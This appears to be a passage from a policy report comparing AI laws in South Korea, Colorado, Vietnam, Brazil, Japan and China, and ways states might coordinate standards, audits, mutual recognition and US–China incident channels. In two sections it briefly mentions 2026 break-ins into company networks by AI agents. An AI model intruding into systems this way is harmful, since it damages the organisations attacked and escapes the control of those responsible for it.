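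Operators only have to "make efforts" to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before offering it, but public bodies must give priority to products that have undergone such an assessment, under the article quoted in *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026). A vendor hoping to sell a ranking tool to a ministry therefore has a commercial reason to carry out the assessment.

The Act also covers very large models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists two further criteria: state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

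South Korea has deliberately kept enforcement of its AI law light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Digital Today. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry in charge rejected calls to suspend the law's duties. However, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

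### Who counts as providing AI

Korean companies have had trouble working out whether the high-impact class applies to them. By late September 2026 the government's help desk had received 461 online queries, 117 of them about what counts as high-impact, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. A law professor told the newspaper that people could reasonably disagree about what a "significant" impact is, and that binding law, not guidance, should define it.

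*어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, pointed out a larger gap at a seminar in November. The Act's duties depend on "providing" AI. A bank that builds its own loan-scoring system could argue that it provides customers with loans and only uses the AI internally. It might then not have to tell applicants about the system, and people who don't know that AI assessed them are unlikely to challenge the result. An employer that built its own ranking tool could make the same argument. Kang said the law should rule this argument out, without claiming that it was correct.

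Human involvement doesn't settle the classification either. If a recruiter only consults the tool's scores, someone has to establish how much the scores influenced the decision. Kang wanted clearer criteria for this too.

### Colorado replaces its law before using it

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was the closest American equivalent of the EU's high-risk class. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required deployers to carry out impact assessments. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June.

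In April 2026 xAI sued to challenge Colorado's AI law (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it on 12 May (Digital Policy Alert), and the governor signed it on 14 May. Mills reported in October that the lawsuit was continuing and enforcement was suspended. The old law never applied, and its replacement covers decisions made from 1 January 2027.

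Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the high-risk label and covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people. This test is broader than New York City's because it also covers an employer that gives the interview more weight than the software's score. The bill applies even to an employer that built its own tool, because a deployer's duties don't depend on providing AI to anyone else.

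Suppose the tool ranks a Colorado applicant 40th out of 500, and the employer interviews only the top 20. The employer must already have disclosed that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language and tell the applicant what rights they have. The applicant can then correct a wrong graduation date in the data but can't demand that the employer correct the score.

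The applicant can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, avoid defaulting to the tool's output and have the authority to overturn the decision. This requires much more human involvement than a recruiter's signature on a ranked list. But the employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 480 rejected applicants may argue that individual reviews would cost too much.

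The vendor must give the employer instructions, known limitations and a description of the categories of training data, as far as it knows them. Neither company has to commission an audit or complete an impact assessment.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature assumed that the attorney general's department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post, and provided $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year. The duties start halfway through that year, but the sum still suggests that legislators expected few investigations.

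Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law. A court would divide fault between the vendor and the employer, and neither can shift liability for its own discrimination to the other by contract. A vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to.

### Vietnam and Brazil keep several levels

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into three risk levels. A high-risk system could significantly harm people's lives, health or lawful rights, or harm public interests or national security. A medium-risk system could mislead people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk.

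Providers classify their own systems and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any in the upper two risk levels. Some high-risk systems on an official list need certification from an outside body before use, while providers can assess the others themselves. Systems already in use generally have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have six months more.

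A tool that ranks applicants could be high-risk in Vietnam because a wrongful rejection harms the applicant's lawful interests, but how the law treats it depends partly on the official list. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone operated it correctly, the law has the deployer compensate the victim first, then recover the money from the provider if their contract allows it.

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text resembles the European model in that it bans systems of "excessive risk" and lists high-risk uses, including screening and evaluating job applicants. Anyone who puts a high-risk system on the market would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. Applicants would have the right to receive an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review. The data protection authority would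 coordinate enforcement with sector regulators, and fines could reach 50 million reais per violation.

### Japan and China

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, has no risk classes or fines. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give advice. Privacy and employment laws still apply to a ranking tool.

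Japan also relies on voluntary guidelines for AI businesses. 総務省's *チェックリスト[全主体向け]* (2024), a checklist from the communications ministry, includes questions about whether a company has considered potential biases, whether those it can't avoid are acceptable in terms of fairness, and whether it can, within reason, account for the origin of its data. A vendor can use these questions to examine its tool but doesn't have to show anyone its answers.

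China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the TC260 standards committee published in September 2025, sets five grades of risk, from low to extremely severe. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it, so a tool that ranks job applicants could receive a higher grade on a national job platform than in a small company. In the EU, the number of applicants doesn't change the tool's risk class.

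The framework is voluntary, so an applicant's legal protection comes mainly from China's 2021 privacy law. The law requires companies to carry out an impact assessment before using personal data for automated decisions. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse the decision if it was made by automated means alone.

### The ranking tool compared

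The table assumes that a vendor sells the tool to an employer, which uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

| | Class | Main duties | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | High-impact, if the effect on applicants is significant | Vendor manages risks, explains results and keeps records | Vendor first; ministry can confirm the class and order corrections | In force, with most fines deferred |
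| Vietnam | Probably high-risk | Vendor assesses conformity and notifies the ministry | Vendor, or an outside certifier if the official list requires one | In force, with time for existing systems to comply |
| Brazil | High-risk | Impact assessment, explanation and human review | Companies first, then regulators | Senate bill |
| Japan | None | No binding duties specific to AI | Nobody in advance | In force |
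| China | Depends on use, capability and scale | Employer assesses privacy impact and explains decisions | Employer first, then regulators | Grading voluntary, privacy law binding |
| Colorado | Covered, if the ranking materially influences decisions | Vendor documents the tool; employer gives notice, explanation and review | Attorney general, after a suspected violation | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

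None of these governments clearly requires an independent audit of the tool before an employer uses it. Vietnam comes closest, since it could put such tools on its certification list. The EU also lets vendors assess their own tools, so the other countries inherited this weakness from the European model.

The risk classes also cover different harms. Korea's definition concerns people's lives, safety and rights, while Vietnam's also covers national interests and security. China's framework likewise treats threats to the state and social stability as AI risks. The difference matters little for a ranking tool, but a chatbot that criticises the government might count as dangerous under a scheme that protects political stability, even if it harms no individual.

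Korea and Vietnam place most duties on the company that supplies the AI, which knows the tool best. Colorado places more of them on the employer that uses it in hiring. The employer knows which applicants it rejected and can change those decisions, but it depends on the supplier for the facts it has to explain. If the supplier's documents describe the training data only as "employment records", the employer can't tell an applicant much more.

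### The case for lighter or sector rules

Critics argue that general classes cover too much. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects to Korea's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". It would limit the Act to AI systems that create new problems for regulators. By that standard, regulators could leave a tool that ranks job applicants to employment law, because hiring discrimination is an old problem that a simple scoring formula can also cause.

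Strict rules can also discourage useful products. In an August 2026 memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), the US government's personnel office told agencies that they might be compromising the efficiency and quality of hiring by failing to use AI. If a tool would shorten the wait for a job or find better candidates, keeping it off the market also hurts applicants.

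Taiwan has tried to combine sector expertise with a common method. In July, its digital ministry (數位發展部) published *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), under which each sector's regulator writes its own rules but follows the same steps to identify, assess and respond to risks. A health regulator can decide what error rate matters in a diagnosis, and a bank regulator can do the same for loans. Colorado's general law also makes some allowance for sector-specific rules. For example, a lender can use the notice that federal credit law requires if it also meets the state's requirements.

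Classifying AI risk sector by sector has limits in hiring. Banks, hospitals and supermarkets can all buy the same tool for ranking job applicants, but a rule from the bank regulator protects only people who apply for jobs at banks. A general risk class for hiring tools covers applicants in every sector and gives the vendor one set of duties.

A general risk class may not address the main problem in a particular use. *적소적재 채용 전략을 위한 AI 정책과 활용 동향 분석* (2025), a comparison of AI hiring policies, found that despite the AI Basic Act, Korea had no rules specific to hiring and no duty to audit for bias or disclose how a tool scores applicants. The most sensible arrangement for a tool that ranks applicants would probably be a general class that brings it under the law, with specific bias tests set by employment authorities.

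### Cost and effect

There is little evidence on what these laws cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The Chamber also wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. It has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint about timing is reasonable, because the attorney general was still taking comments on a draft in late October for duties that start in January. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

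The EU's cost estimate for high-risk products is a poor guide to costs in Colorado, which requires much less. In Korea, uncertainty about the rules may cost companies as much as complying with them. Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor who heads an AI association, told Financial News (2026) that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation, and gave the definition of high-impact AI as the main example. The help desk's figures are consistent with this view, although they count only companies that contacted it.

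There is even less evidence on whether applicants are treated more fairly, because Korea has deferred most enforcement and Colorado's duties haven't started. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many companies got time to correct a violation, with separate figures for developers and deployers. The report doesn't have to include selection rates, so it may not show whether employers' tools have become less biased.

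## 2023 to 2026: how standards could shape relations between states

A vendor that sells a CV-ranking tool in South Korea, Colorado and the EU has to learn three sets of rules. It would save money if one set satisfied all three governments, and whoever wrote that set would influence hiring software far beyond their own borders. A standard can gain force abroad because companies want access to a large market, trade law favours it, governments accept each other's checks, or countries that ignore it lose trade.

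### Market access and the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules through companies' own commercial choices. A company that changes a product for the EU may find it cheaper to sell the changed version everywhere, even if no other government requires it. Bradford's theory sets five conditions:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
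- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies can't escape the rules by moving, because the rules apply wherever the customers are.
- Making separate versions for different markets is expensive or impractical.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to the draft AI Act. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change what they sell outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments pass similar laws. They tentatively expected both effects from parts of the Act.

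The last condition usually decides the *de facto* effect. Suppose the CV vendor would spend €1.5 million a year to maintain a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world. If selling the compliant version there would instead cost €1 million a year in extra expenses and lost customers, the vendor would sell one version everywhere. If the EU's rules forced it to remove a feature worth €4 million a year abroad, it would keep two versions.

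A second version is most expensive when it has to diverge from the first early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". A company can change a label at the end, but different training data may require a second training run. They thought a *de facto* effect was particularly likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers, and certain legal technology, and less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, whose markets are more regional.

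The forecast has been more accurate for laws than for products. South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil's Senate all chose risk classes resembling the EU's, but with different contents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU and South Korea define general-purpose AI by a property of the model itself and add a numerical trigger. Their numbers differ, and the similar structure of the two laws isn't enough to let a vendor use its EU paperwork in South Korea.

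The United States has followed the EU less. Colorado replaced its version of the high-risk class before that version took effect. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter legislation than the EU, and at federal level it hasn't. But New York City and Illinois require outside audits that EU law doesn't, so the EU has no stricter audit rule for them to adopt.

Nobody can yet test the *de facto* forecast properly for high-risk products, because the EU postponed its duties for them until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies have little reason to redesign a product worldwide for rules that don't apply yet. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to offer the first influential working definition of trustworthy AI, but South Korea's duties are already in force and Colorado's start in January 2027. A vendor may therefore design its tool around those laws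 and adapt it for Europe later. The delay also gives governments that are considering copying the Act a reason to wait and see whether companies can comply with it.

The postponement left the EU's rules for general-purpose models in place. The case for a Brussels effect is stronger for these rules because training a second frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive. OpenAI wrote a single governance framework to meet both the EU's code and Californian law, as the theory predicts when two sets of duties overlap. But it kept that framework separate from its main safety policy, and Californian law was part of the reason for writing it. The investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that the Commission was reportedly planning in December would be a harder test of the theory, because the Commission would be asking American companies to change how they test models at home.

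### Why trade law favours international standards

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to stop governments from using product rules to shut out foreign goods. If a relevant international standard exists, a government must use it as a basis for its technical regulations, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If the government follows the standard for such an aim, the WTO presumes that its regulation doesn't create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Bodies that write voluntary standards and accept the agreement's code of good practice have a similar duty to use international standards as a basis for their own.

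A dispute over tinned fish shows how a country can use an international standard to challenge a trading partner's rules. The EU allowed only one species, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard also allowed related species under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which caught one of those species, challenged the EU's rule and won in 2002. It won because the EU hadn't based its rule on the international standard, and Peru had shown that the standard would have served the EU's aims. The EU then changed its rule.

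The same could happen with AI in a medical scanner. Suppose an international standard sets a test for whether the software works on images from different machines. A country that adopts the test has a strong defence if an exporter's government complains, whereas one that invents a different test may have to explain why. The experts who wrote the international test would have influenced the laws of countries that never sent anyone to the meetings.

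The agreement requires international standards bodies to be open to at least all WTO members, but it doesn't list which bodies qualify. In 2000, a WTO committee decided that they should also be transparent, impartial, based on consensus and attentive to developing countries. The obvious candidates for AI are ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The Frontier Model Forum, NIST and Europe's JTC 21 don't meet the membership test.

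Governments care about seats at ISO and the ITU because other governments have a legal reason to follow the standards written there. National standards bodies vote in ISO, while governments are the members of the ITU. In both, the people who propose a project and edit the draft have more influence than those who only vote at the end, so a government that pays for experts to do this work can get its preferred test into the standard.

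The legal pressure to adopt international standards has limits. The EU declined to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands because the standard doesn't match the AI Act, a reason that fits the exception for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate. Many AI standards also set no limit on risk, so two countries can follow the same standard and still ban different products.

The agreement covers goods, which clearly include a scanner with built-in AI. A CV-ranking tool that an employer uses online is probably a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker. Enforcement is also unreliable. The WTO's appeal body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, and governments that lose a case have since been able to stall it by appealing.

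### Crosswalks, joint tests and mutual recognition

Governments can keep different rules and still spare companies some repeated work. The easiest step is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another. In 2023, the United States and Singapore published a crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is a voluntary guide, and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework.

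Some of the matches are close. The crosswalk matches NIST's item on risks from other companies' software and data with Singaporean checks on where data came from and whether a supplier's accuracy claims are true. A CV vendor that had done those checks would have much of what it needed for NIST's item.

Other matches are loose. The crosswalk matches NIST's item on categorising a system with Singaporean items on informing users, preferring explainable models and recording a model's provenance. A vendor could do all three without categorising its system. The crosswalk therefore helps a company find overlapping work, but it doesn't establish that satisfying one framework means satisfying the other.

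Joint testing examines whether two governments would get the same result from the same model. Government safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024 and ran a first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results considerably. A model might pass in one country and fail in another because of how the testers phrased the questions or configured the model. Until institutes agree on such details, a government has good reason to repeat a foreign test.

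Mutual recognition goes further, because each government accepts the other's audits or certificates as if its own auditors had produced them. The IEC already runs such arrangements for electrical products. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the IEC's certifiers review one another and that participating jurisdictions may not repeat the tests. The AI Act also lets a certifier outside the EU act as a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country, although most high-risk systems don't need a notified body.

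Agreements between pairs of countries multiply quickly. For *n* countries, the number of pairs is:

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

If each pair of countries signed its own agreement, five countries would need 10 agreements and 20 would need 190. A shared accreditation scheme would need only one agreement that they all join. This is a practical reason to use common rules for auditors, such as ISO/IEC 42006, even where the laws differ.

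Governments have little oversight of frontier models to recognise in one another yet. Illinois's mandatory audits don't start until 2028, and a European regulator would have to rely on redacted reports. The EU's own checks also depend heavily on companies' self-reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament asking the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. A foreign government would have more reason to accept EU oversight if the EU could verify these claims.

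Separate rules in each market are little more than a nuisance for the largest developers. Ten audits at $1 million each would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 2 per cent of its revenue. A vendor with 50 employees could be unable to afford to comply in a second market. Small exporters would gain most from mutual recognition, but they are the least able to send people to negotiate it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

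Trager and colleagues proposed a much stronger arrangement in 2023. A group of states would create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would examine governments instead of companies. It would work as follows:

1. The member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The IAIO checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified ones.
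4. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

The proposal draws on civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but can't ground planes. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet those standards. An airline that wants to fly to the largest markets therefore needs its government to regulate it properly.

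The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering and terrorist financing, assesses 11 outcomes to see whether a country's rules work in practice, and puts countries with weak measures on a "black" or "grey" list. A similar approach to AI could reveal problems that a review of legislation might miss. An assessor who read only the statute might approve of New York City's bias audit law, but testing its enforcement would reveal that the city's helpline misrouted most of the test complaints about it. South Korea, which has a detailed law but is deferring most fines, would also do better in a review of its legislation than in a review of outcomes.

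Trager and colleagues suggest one possible set of standards. Governments would license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk), the companies that train large models, and the operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed projects. Frontier developers would deal mainly with their own governments, which would reduce the risk of secrets leaking to foreign inspectors.

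The strictest version certifies a country only if its domestic law includes the trade bans. International agreements often fail because punishing a violator is a burden that each country would prefer another to take on. With the bans already in law, the punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to organise to stop it. Trager and colleagues cite research showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. They also acknowledge that if one or a few large markets left, others could follow until little of the arrangement remained.

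Customs officials would find AI much harder to control than aircraft, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A regulator can see which airline a plane belongs to, but a foreign model can be one component of a payroll program, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public. An import ban would need reliable records of which model each product contains, similar to a bill of materials. A ban based on the country where the AI was developed would also have to comply with the WTO's rules against discrimination, probably by qualifying for an exception for safety or national security.

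The largest obstacle is political. The major powers didn't want more countries to have nuclear weapons, which made nuclear inspections easier to organise, but their interests in AI diverge more. If the United States joined and China didn't, the import and export bans would largely formalise the division between them. If both joined, each would worry that the other was using the inspections to learn about its companies.

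### What the international forums have produced

Several forums could develop common standards or decide which ones governments use.

| Forum | Participants | Results by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments, with companies reporting voluntarily | Eleven principles, a code of conduct and a public reporting framework |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; governments, companies and others in the Dialogue | A preliminary scientific report and a two-day meeting |
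| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, including China | A founding agreement |
| US–China talks | The two governments | An agreement to create an incident channel, a dialogue and, according to a US official, an understanding on military AI |

The G7 started the Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, developed the reporting framework at the G7's request, according to the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from ISED, Canada's industry department. Companies answer set questions about how they follow the code, and their answers appear online. The principles recommend outside testing and traceable datasets, but the framework is a form of self-assessment. It may help governments take a modest first step towards accepting the same answers from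 companies by asking them the same questions.

The UN has concentrated on evidence and discussion. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a report covering seven areas, from AI capabilities to human rights. The panel found that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. A week later, participants at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva called for an inclusive global system and concrete measures instead of abstract ethics, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). A shared scientific assessment could help committees agree on which dangers to test for, but auditors cannot apply the panel's report as a standard.

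China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, says that under the agreement WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are too general to show whether it will write technical standards, promote Chinese ones or mainly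 provide training.

### The US–China talks

The United States and China have made some progress on communicating about AI but very little on agreeing on rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards earlier in the year but signed nothing. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that their governments held a first AI dialogue in September, even as Trump publicly rejected such safeguards.

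After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but some experts valued the working-level contacts.

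An incident channel needs a definition of an incident. Most of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents would probably not have counted under the definition in Illinois law. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company's network and caused little damage, the two governments would need to know in advance whether that required a call, how quickly, and what information to share. This may be the most useful standard to agree on first, because neither government would have to accept the other's domestic rules.

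The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

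### Common rules, linked blocs or separate regimes

The main argument for common rules is that existing laws cover similar topics. The mapping of middle powers found that almost every jurisdiction addressed the same four functions in similar terms, borrowing from the same few international documents. The break-ins have also given governments a shared problem. Uuk reports that the EU is renewing its push for a global agreement through the G7, G20 and UN, and hopes Trump will be more willing to compromise after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

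Even if that political hope came true, the technical differences would remain. China's data standard lists inciting subversion of the state as a safety risk, a category Western governments could hardly adopt. Common rules are more likely for narrow matters, such as how to fingerprint a dataset, report an incident or run a cybersecurity test, than for what AI may generate or how much unfairness is acceptable.

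In a world of linked blocs, groups of countries would keep their own laws but accept each other's audits. Crosswalks, the network of safety institutes and international rules for certifiers are all steps towards this. So far they mostly connect vocabularies and test methods, and the laws still require companies to deal with each regulator separately. Illinois and California haven't coordinated their rules for recognising auditors, although both are US states with similar laws on frontier AI.

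The blocs may also overlap. Brazil was a founding member of WAICO, but its Senate has approved a bill resembling the EU's law. If Brazil passes the bill, Brazilian companies might want the EU to accept their assessments while their government works with China on training and development. Countries in this position have reason to prefer ISO standards, which are less closely tied to any one power.

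Current evidence points most strongly to separate regimes. In the same mapping, the rules differ on nearly everything beyond the common topics, including which models they cover and whether they come from a general AI law or a single sector's regulator. The differences are often large enough to change a company's duties. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the thresholds in South Korea and California.

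Separate national rules have some value while nobody knows which rules work. If one country requires audits and another relies on disclosure, researchers can compare the results, provided both countries collect comparable evidence. A bad global standard would repeat the same mistake everywhere. But separate rules do little when a company releases a dangerous model in the least regulated country and people elsewhere download it.

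### Secret and military systems

None of these routes works well for systems that governments keep secret. The EU AI Act excludes purely military systems. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, also excludes military and intelligence systems, on the grounds that they will probably need a different approach. These exclusions make agreement easier but leave a large gap, since a military could use the same kind of model as a civilian company without the same checks.

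The understanding on military decisions shows why verification is difficult. If both countries promised that an officer must approve any strike that an AI system recommends before it is carried out, an inspector would need access to classified software and records to check compliance, and engineers could change the software after the inspector left. Even accurate records might show only that an officer pressed a button two seconds after each recommendation. The promise would need a standard for how much time and information the officer must have, and neither government is likely to let the other measure that in a real operation.

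Inspectors could count hardware more easily. Trager and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced AI chips, similar to the tracking of nuclear material. A government could then check, without seeing any model, whether a declared data centre held the declared number of chips. But the same chips can train medical or military models, so the count would show a country's computing capacity but not how it was used. AAL-4 audits might reveal more, but they were still infeasible in January 2026.

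Inspection can also spread the technology it is meant to control. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. A developer's home government would similarly fear that foreign inspectors with access to a frontier model could learn its secrets.

### Poorer countries' voice

Countries have equal votes on ISO drafts but unequal influence, because changing a draft requires specialists who can attend meetings for years. If a committee writes a speech recognition test using only widely spoken languages, a product could pass but work poorly for many people in a country that sent no specialists. That country might find it legally and commercially awkward to demand a different test.

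Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". WAICO appeals partly to countries that feel excluded, and China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If these places went only to the other 28 founding members, in equal shares, each would get about 36 a year. This could help a small ministry considerably, but trainees may also come to prefer the standards of the power that trained them.

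Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some seats on the IAIO's board for countries with advanced AI industries and others for countries without them. The International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees seats to the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic groups. Powerful states may refuse to join without extra influence, but giving them that influence may make poorer states distrust the body.

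The IAIO could also monitor companies at the request of governments that can't afford their own inspectors. This would give a small country access to expertise, but not necessarily a say in the criteria. If its companies lost export markets because the government couldn't meet standards written elsewhere, the country would bear much of the cost of a system meant to protect everyone.
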